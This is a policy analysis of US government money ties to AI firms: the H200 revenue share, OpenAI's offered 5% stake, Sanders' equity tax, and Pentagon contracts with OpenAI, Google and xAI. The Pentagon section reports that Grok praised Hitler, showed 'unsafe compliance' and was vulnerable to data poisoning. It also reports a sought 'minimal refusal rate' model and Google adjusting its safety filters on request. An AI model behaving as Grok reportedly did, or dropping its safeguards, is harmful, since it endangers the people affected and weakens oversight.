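Several former US officials opposed the sales. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term, told a congressional hearing that the administration was on the "wrong track," as Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) reported. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls under President Biden, called the H200 "the one thing holding China back in AI," according to Introl's *Trump Lets Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China for 25% Revenue Cut*.

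McGuire's claim is probably too strong. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. But the labs that made these models would still benefit from more computing power, and Washington can cut off rented chips abroad more easily than chips inside China.

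The House passed a bill to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Senators proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China and requiring the Commerce Department to track where chips go. As Tang describes them, these bills would restrict China's access to chips but would not change the revenue share.

Nvidia spent months lobbying for the sales. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." Since he left, the company has become more cautious, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export controls.

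Beijing did more than Congress to limit the trade. It withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, several times Nvidia's reported licensed sales, so the company has probably not counted most of them as sold. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

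### Did the money change the decision?

The government earns money from a revenue share only by approving sales, which gives it a financial reason not to restrict them. Owning a stake in a chipmaker creates a weaker conflict, because the company can also grow by selling to allies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the August 2025 deal as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. If such deals became normal, officials could start to treat security rules as something to sell. The government also raised its share when it approved a more powerful chip, which makes the arrangement look like a sale of export approvals.

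However, the sums are small for a government. In December 2025, TBPN Digest's *Trump approves NVIDIA H200 chip sales to China* estimated possible sales of $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter, which would have brought the Treasury at most $5 billion a year. By comparison, Nvidia's income tax expense was $11.8 billion in the quarter to July 2026 alone, though some of that went to other countries. Officials would also have had little reason to cap China's purchases if they had mainly wanted revenue.

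A rival explanation is that officials wanted the sales anyway, to keep China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument in a television interview in July 2025, before the government announced its 15 percent share. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, and every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker. Beijing's reluctance suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously. But this explanation does not account for the 15 percent charge, which makes the Chinese market less profitable for Nvidia. The policy could also backfire, since Chinese companies have overtaken foreign ones before, as in solar panels.

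The order of events fits the dependence theory slightly better than the financial one. Fortune (2025) reported that the government began issuing H20 licenses in July, before it announced the revenue share. Nvidia's annual report dates the licenses to August, so officials may have promised them first and asked for payment before issuing them. Either way, the government had probably decided to allow the sales before it set its share of the revenue.

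Trade diplomacy explains more than either theory. Bessent called the chip controls a "negotiating chip" in talks with China, and Lutnick linked the return of chip sales to agreements on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Diplomacy also seems to have made enforcement less strict where the government had no revenue to gain. In November 2026 Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

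That same month, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and required extra licenses for sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. This shows that officials were willing to hurt a company that pays the government, but the revenue share did not apply to the sales at risk. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad also have more reason to buy licensed H200s. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked the rules to a scandal over Huang, who had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

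The main safety question here is whether the United States can keep technology from a rival, and its decision to license the H200 weakened the controls meant to do that. The ban on military use depends partly on buyers keeping their word. None of the listed conditions requires buyers to test the models they train, so the sales could increase the number of powerful models without making any of them safer.

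The money probably did not cause the decision to allow the sales, but it may have made the decision easier to defend, because Trump could present a concession to China as income for the United States. A company that met every security condition but refused to pay would better test whether licenses depend on payment. If the Commerce Department turned it down, payment would clearly be a requirement.

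## OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the US government

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government 5 percent of its shares as a gift. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, months before the government bought into Intel. As of October 2026, the proposal was still only an idea. If it goes ahead, the government will own part of a company that it also regulates, buys from and sometimes asks to delay releasing a model.

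### From a private pitch to a 5 percent offer

NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* made the talks public on June 4, 2026. Its sources described a plan in which AI companies would voluntarily give the government shares, and the government might pay the returns to every household. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had suggested a similar plan, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI and could invest in both AI developers and companies that use their products.

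Trump responded the next day, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he had spoken to all the companies (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He expected people to like AI better as a result.

In early July the Financial Times reported that the proposed stake was 5 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share of its equity, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would. Each of their stakes would also be worth more than OpenAI's. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values 5 percent of Anthropic at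 $48.25 billion, and the same share of Google or Meta would be worth even more.

A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark that he had spoken to all the companies, unless he meant a more general conversation. Trump was still undecided in the fall. In an interview that TIME published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing the labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

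Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* describes Altman's model as a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. The Alaska fund, created in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 and holds about $89 billion. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth roughly half that, and the United States has more than 450 times as many people as Alaska. The Alaska fund also receives oil money every year, whereas OpenAI would presumably give its shares once.

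The US government does not yet have a body set up to hold the shares. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, in February 2025. But an executive order cannot create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. American Action Forum says Congress would also have to choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to invest, sell and spend the proceeds.

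### Why give shares away?

OpenAI says it made the offer to share the gains from AI more widely. It also has a public relations problem, since 55 percent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to a poll that NOTUS cites. Yash Kalash, a researcher writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that giving up a small equity stake may hurt a lab less than punitive regulation, antitrust action or a public backlash.

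A 5 percent stake is a steep price for protection against regulation alone, and few shareholders would agree to it on that basis. Suppose OpenAI fears a safety rule that would cut its value by a tenth. Giving away 5 percent of the company pays off only if it lowers the chance of that rule by more than 50 percentage points, for example from 80 percent to 27 percent.

The gift makes more sense if it also brings in customers and investors. Sebastian Mallaby argued on the CFR podcast that OpenAI is short of money and wants to show the market that it has Washington's support before it goes public. He mentioned a New York Times report that Lutnick had called Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and others, asking them to consider Intel as a supplier. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, doubted that OpenAI needed the help, because it can easily raise capital. If she is right, the stake is hard to defend as industrial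 policy, which usually aims to fund things that private investors won't.

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) question whether companies that depend on government contracts and approvals could give such a stake voluntarily. That doubt applies more to the rivals Altman wants to include than to OpenAI, which raised the idea itself.

### Half of every large AI company

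Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have ten times the stake OpenAI offered. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the resulting sovereign wealth fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed smaller offers as "tip money" and also wants the public to have half.

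The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that this would include Tesla, Nvidia and Dell. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and appoint representatives to each company's board. These representatives could vote only to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists one commission seat for an AI safety expert. Reason's account of the bill text instead lists seats for the AI industry and national security, which could produce a much less cautious commission.

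With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one alone. That suits Sanders' aim of letting the public "slow it down." But managers usually decide when to release a model, so the commission's representatives would first have to get the board to take over that decision. They would also have to weigh public safety against four other goals.

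Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Huddleston and DeHaven add that it probably violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Reason argues that the plan defeats itself because companies that act against their financial interests will not stay profitable enough to support the fund. This overstates the risk, since a profitable company can give up some income without failing, and the representatives would have to protect its solvency. Still, every cautious decision could lower the payments Sanders has promised.

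David Sacks, an investor and until recently Trump's AI czar, wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives, whom he blamed for frightening the public with predictions of mass job losses. But he opposed the plan because he thinks government and AI companies are already merging and public ownership would speed this up. In his view, a government in control of AI could spy on Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quotes Sacks' warning that the country could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style "social credit system."

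Sacks' objection is about surveillance rather than accidents. It is much stronger against a government with half the votes than against one with a 5 percent stake and no votes. Even without shares, a government can buy AI for surveillance if a lab will sell it. Still, Axios reports that Sacks is partly worried about what Democrats would do with government stakes, and his point holds for either party because any powers that one administration negotiates will pass to the next.

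### What a safety rule would cost the public

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. A safety rule that cut the valuation by a tenth would reduce OpenAI's paper value by $85.2 billion, of which the public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The table compares this stake with larger holdings, assuming that each fund pays out 5 percent of its value a year to 340 million Americans.

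| Public holding | Value | Loss if it falls by a tenth | Yearly payment per person | Cut in that payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion | $6.26 | $0.63 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $13.36 | $1.34 |
| Sanders' fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion | $1,029 | $103 |

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that such losses could make the government less willing to enforce safety rules. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren also fears a bailout, because a government with shares in a failing lab would have a strong incentive to rescue it.

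The $4.3 billion should not influence a careful regulator, because a proper cost-benefit analysis of the rule already includes the full $85.2 billion, whoever owns the shares. The stake matters only to officials who give more weight to the government's money than to other people's.

Suppose officials do think this way and count only the government's own losses and harm to the public. The same rule would reduce the chance of a disaster that makes OpenAI worthless and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. If the government owned no shares, they would accept the rule for any reduction in risk. If it owned 5 percent, they would want the risk to fall by at least 0.4 percentage points, because the rule would cost the government about 0.4 percent of the roughly $1.04 trillion at stake. If it owned 50 percent, they would want a reduction of at least 3 points. A private shareholder who ignored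 harm to others would want at least 10.

In this example, even a selfish government is a much more cautious owner than a private investor, though less so as its stake grows. The difference shrinks for smaller disasters. If the damage to the public were $10 billion, a government with 5 percent would want a reduction of about 8 points, almost as much as the private shareholder would.

Officials would probably respond to more immediate pressures. An engineer who tests models at the Commerce Department has little reason to think about a fund that someone else manages, especially if the fund has no plans to sell. The Commerce secretary would have more reason to think about the shares if the department held them, as it does with Intel. OpenAI reportedly hopes to be worth $1 trillion when it goes public, and officials might be reluctant to announce a strict rule the week before the offering. A president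 who boasts about the government's paper profits, as Trump does with Intel, could ask them to wait.

Payments to households could influence policy through voters. Few people would oppose a safety rule to save 63 cents a year, but many might oppose one that costs a family of four more than $400. Sanders' plan would give a public commission the power to restrain AI companies, but it would also give almost every voter a reason to want those companies' share prices to rise.

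### Which kind of stake would be safest?

Kalash proposes a non-voting stake in a separate public fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI and with no say over what models produce. This would limit the conflict of interest, but the shares would not make AI safer, since the fund could not demand a test or stop a release. Kalash also suggests attaching conditions to public support for labs, such as testing their models for safety and depositing safety documents with a third party in case the labs fail. These conditions would probably do more for safety than the shares.

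A public fund could reduce the conflict further by selling most of its OpenAI shares and buying a mix of other companies, roughly as OpenAI's own proposal suggests. The fund would then depend much less on one lab's success. If OpenAI made up 2 percent of a $42.6 billion fund, the rule in the example would cost the fund about $85 million instead of $4.3 billion.

Voting shares would give the government some influence over safety, but 5 percent of the votes would rarely decide the outcome. The larger risk is that a government with a small stake buys more shares when it wants more control. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* reports that France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent, so that it could defeat the board over voting rights. A promise to stay passive would therefore need to include a limit on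 buying more shares. A government could also use its votes to stop a lab from refusing military work.

A golden share with a veto over dangerous releases would come closest to a safety check. If the share paid no dividends and had no resale value, officials would have no financial reason to approve a release. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether the administration wants such rights over AI labs. In an essay covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have a similar power through legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

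A law would be a better way than a golden share to give the government a veto over dangerous models. It would bind every lab, whereas a golden share would bind only the labs that had issued one and give the others a head start. Congress could define what counts as dangerous, and companies could challenge a decision in court. The terms of a golden share might be secret or vague, and R Street worries that the president would use one to influence what models tell people. But a golden share would be quicker to arrange, which matters if Congress cannot agree on a law. Either kind of veto would miss some dangers if it covered only public releases, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a lab can misuse one internally.

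Altman's plan for an equal stake in every lab addresses favoritism. Suppose a rule costs OpenAI $85 billion, but $60 billion of that goes to its rivals as customers switch. A fund with 5 percent of OpenAI alone loses about $4.3 billion, while a fund with 5 percent of every lab loses about $1.3 billion. But the plan would also give officials more reason to protect the whole industry from a rule that made every lab less valuable.

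American Action Forum opposes government stakes across the industry because government directors on competing boards would be tempted to coordinate the companies, and less competition would mean less innovation. US antitrust law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing firms for similar reasons. However, some coordination could help prevent accidents. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut corners because each wants to win. An owner of every team would not care which one won, and could tell all the labs to slow down together. This would work only if the government had enough votes to influence the labs, and Altman's proposal is mainly about paying dividends.

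### Would foreign customers still trust American labs?

The United States spent years questioning whether other countries could trust Huawei, a telecoms company with close ties to the Chinese government. Quartz suggests that allies may start asking the same about OpenAI or Anthropic if Washington takes a meaningful stake. A German hospital that uses ChatGPT to summarize patient records might worry that American officials could read them or cut off the service during a trade dispute.

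A small passive stake would add little to either danger. Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether a stake could give the government a new way to get user data, but shareholders ordinarily have no right to see customers' records. The government can already cut off foreign users without owning a stake, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Voting control or a golden share would be more worrying, because officials could then influence how a lab treats its foreign customers without issuing a public order.

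Customers may not study the terms that closely, though, and rival companies would mention the US government's shares when selling against OpenAI. If distrust spread, more countries would fund their own labs, adding competitors to the race. Some customers might switch to Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, even to remove the safeguards. On the other hand, suspicious foreign regulators might inspect American models more thoroughly and find problems that US officials had missed.

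### No sign of special treatment yet

Six days before the Financial Times reported the 5 percent offer, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman had first suggested a stake more than a year earlier, so making the offer had not exempted the company from oversight. This is only weak evidence against the critics, who mainly worry about what officials would do once they owned the shares.

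Trump's views would make the effect of a stake difficult to measure. In the TIME interview he repeated his opposition to AI regulation, saying it could put companies out of business. If the government took shares in OpenAI and he then opposed a safety rule, he might well have opposed it anyway. The effect would be clearer under a later president who favored strict rules and had to decide whether to impose one that reduced the value of the government's shares.

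## Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI

The Pentagon buys AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Unlike a shareholder, a customer has to agree with the developer on how it may use a model, so the main safety issue in these contracts is how far they limit military and surveillance use. The contracts also affect the risk of accidents, because they help determine which safeguards apply to the military versions.

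### From prototypes to classified networks

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting." According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the Pentagon pays for services as it orders them, and in August 2025 an official would not say whether it had ordered any.

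In 2026 the Pentagon extended the arrangement to its classified networks, which carry war plans and intelligence. xAI agreed in February, OpenAI signed on February 27, and Google followed in the spring. On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use." Anthropic is not on the list because it insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in response.

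Most military staff use the models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI site, for unclassified work such as planning and paperwork. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. Google's Gemini was the first model on the site, in December 2025, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

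### What the contract papers show

The public knows more about these deals than about most defense contracts because The Intercept sued for the documents. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

All four July 2025 agreements include two-way information sharing. The labs can receive military datasets for testing their models, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for using AI. In return, they tell the Pentagon how well their models perform and what they expect future models to do. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI.

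The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models and to take part in tabletop exercises, in which engineers, policy experts and officials act out a crisis. For example, officers might use a model's advice to respond to a fictional cyberattack, then discover that the model had misidentified the attacking country. These terms support the hopeful view of government partnership, since officials could learn about a dangerous capability months before release.

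Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She also thinks their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored speculative dangers that suit the companies. Her criticism is a good reason to test models independently. The forecasts are still worth having, because only the lab knows much about a model it has not finished, but their value depends on whether anyone at the Pentagon checks them.

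OpenAI's contract of February 27, 2026, goes further by letting the company place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands and in theaters of war. Engineers there could notice misuse that nobody at headquarters would see, but their job is to help the military use the model, and secrecy rules would make it hard to raise an alarm outside. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that proves little because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

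### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has published part of its contract for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses and paraphrases other terms.

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes." It also requires use to be consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols," but the Pentagon writes those requirements and many of the protocols itself. The clause therefore gives OpenAI almost no protection beyond existing law.

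The clause on autonomous weapons forbids the model to direct them independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This mostly repeats existing rules. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define those levels. Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out in a letter to the Pentagon that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon approved a drone swarm that picks its own targets, the clause would probably not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model in it. The ban on other high-stakes automated decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

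OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by loosening its rules. That would go beyond existing law. But in the published clauses, only Directive 3000.09 has a date, and it appears in a sentence about testing. The limit on weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so OpenAI's claim may depend on text it has not released.

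The original surveillance clause was weak too. It required compliance with the Constitution and various statutes, and prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On March 2, OpenAI announced stronger wording, under which the Pentagon "shall not" intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies.

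The new wording in OpenAI's amended contract goes beyond existing law. It forbids using the model to identify everyone at a protest from phone location records bought from a data broker, at least if the tracking is deliberate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that current law allows mass surveillance of this kind. It would be harder to object under the contract if the Pentagon collected many Americans' messages while studying a foreign suspect's. The new sentence also begins with "consistent with applicable laws," which a government lawyer could cite to argue that it bans nothing new, although its reference to purchased data makes that argument difficult.

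The Pentagon also told OpenAI that Defense Department intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. By contrast, the clause on domestic policing adds no restrictions beyond existing law, including the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which restricts the use of soldiers as police.

The technical terms probably matter more than the legal ones. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. This limit goes further than the law requires. OpenAI argues that it rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep flying when the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection. A model in the cloud can also draw up a list of targets for people to strike.

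OpenAI also says it keeps full control of the safety stack, can run and update its own classifiers, and will involve safety researchers with security clearances. This control is the most important term for preventing accidents, and it too goes beyond existing law. If a classifier flags a request to track an American journalist, for example, OpenAI can block the answer without first winning a dispute over what the contract means. OpenAI describes this control but doesn't quote the clause that grants it, which may be in the redacted oversight section.

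OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but it would have to discover the breach on a classified network and then risk a fight with the government. Amodei called the whole contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. That seems too harsh for the amended version, which includes a surveillance limit that OpenAI could enforce with its own software, but it is fair to the clauses on weapons.

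### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reportedly gave up the control over safeguards that OpenAI says it kept. Its agreement, an amendment to the 2025 contract, requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to 9to5Google. PYMNTS reported that under another clause, the government "should not" use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The deal gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, according to Tom's Hardware.

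| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | "Shall not," if deliberate | "Should not," without human oversight | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | Not where law or policy requires human control | "Should not," without human oversight | Unknown |
| Who controls safety settings | OpenAI | Google changes them on request | Unknown |
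| Evidence | Clauses published by OpenAI | One anonymous source | Press reports |

Google's clause covers target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not mention. But the clause says "should not," which is weaker than "shall not," and a general could argue that monthly review by an officer gives a surveillance program appropriate oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

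The reported terms of Google's deal could be wrong. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that Google has never confirmed them and that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single anonymous source. Google says it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

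The public knows even less about xAI's contract, which neither side has published. The company accepted use in all lawful scenarios, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). It may have negotiated limits like OpenAI's, but it has announced none.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that P00003, an update to the 2025 contract, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" made for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates." The consumer version of ChatGPT, by contrast, declines to help prioritize targets for airstrikes. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day.

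OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and days later told the reporters that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

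OpenAI's account is plausible, since the two sides could have signed a version with different wording. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. The dispute was unresolved in September 2026. The Justice Department had promised to supply the correct document but had given no date, and OpenAI had not released it. The version signed on February 27 has the same heading on mission models, but all the text under it is blacked out.

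Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. That is partly reasonable, because a military planner cannot use a model that won't discuss bombs. But the legible text does not list any requests the model should still refuse, such as one to monitor American protesters. Fewer refusals would also make OpenAI's other safeguards, like its classifiers, more important.

### The strategy behind the contracts

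The Pentagon's preference for fewer limits is official policy. In the Department of War's January 9 AI strategy (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins." He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo does not define alignment, but in AI the word usually means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

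Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The Pentagon will measure success by speed and by how much people use the systems. A lab that takes three months to adapt its safeguards for military use would therefore look like a worse supplier than one that takes three weeks.

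In the memo, Hegseth also rejected usage policies that limit lawful military work, and he gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. OpenAI's contract contains nearly the same phrase but adds other terms, which shows that a lab could still negotiate some limits.

Hegseth's argument for speed has some merit. If an enemy's software can plan an attack in minutes and an American staff needs a day, caution could get soldiers killed. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the Pentagon would be a team with high enmity and therefore few precautions. But unlike the model's teams, an army that skips its tests does not know how much risk it is taking.

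Another argument for "any lawful use" is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI, so it seems odd for a company to decide how the country fights. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's haste, also worries about private companies making wartime decisions that belong to states. The argument is weaker because Congress has passed few laws on military AI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observes that the strategy omits the department's AI ethics principles but keeps its older preference for human control, which commanders could interpret in different ways or ignore.

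The White House has since become more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 6, 2026, requires national security agencies to test and evaluate their AI systems and bans unlawful surveillance of Americans. The testing requirement improves on Hegseth's memo, but the surveillance ban forbids only what was already illegal. Small Wars Journal calls the memorandum's accountability language strong but its enforcement thin. The memorandum also lets agencies end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, which could discourage labs from insisting on limits.

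### Testing and the warnings about Grok

The Pentagon has published little about how it tests these models. In August 2025, DefenseScoop asked whether officials had vetted the four labs' models before awarding the contracts. An official said the department would assess risks during the prototype work and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, thought officials should simply have said they would work with the companies on testing.

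Shanahan also wanted to know whether the government had received the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. With the weights, government engineers could study a fixed copy of a model. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. Without a fixed copy, test results can quickly go out of date. Khlaaf pointed out that in July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed its instructions. Frequent updates add to the problem because each new model needs new tests.

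Khlaaf also criticized the Pentagon for cutting its independent testing office in half. The department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Several officials raised concerns about Grok. The Wall Street Journal reported that a classified NSA review in November 2024 found security problems in Grok that other models did not have. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because xAI had done too little to attack its own model in search of flaws. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for civilian agencies, found that versions without extra guardrails tended toward "unsafe compliance". People who reviewed Grok for the government also found it unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which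 someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in February 2026, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok's problems up the chain of command. The Pentagon's spokesman told the Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI, "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies." In a letter the next month, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok at all.

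The two agencies responded differently to the same warnings. As of February, the GSA had kept Grok off its own testing site, largely because of safety concerns, while the Pentagon had agreed to put it on classified networks. The Pentagon may have had good reasons, since the NSA had reviewed a much older model and officials found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games. But calling xAI a national champion suggests that the department also wanted the company to succeed.

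The rollout was slower than the strategy required. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil after months of security testing, almost nine months after officials had promised it would arrive soon. Both ChatGPT and Grok met the standard for handling sensitive unclassified data. That standard covers how securely a system stores and processes information, so a model can meet it and still give a commander confident, wrong advice.

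### Small contracts and large leverage

OpenAI's 2025 contract is worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That is no more than 0.2 percent of the company's annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarized. The value of the newer agreements for classified networks is not public, but OpenAI could almost certainly survive without them.

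Future Pentagon contracts could be worth far more than the current ones. In July, the House of Representatives approved a defense bill that authorizes $1.15 trillion of spending (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If OpenAI won 1 percent of that, it would earn $11.5 billion a year, nearly a quarter of its current revenue. A lab that expects military spending on AI to grow may accept poor terms now to remain a Pentagon supplier.

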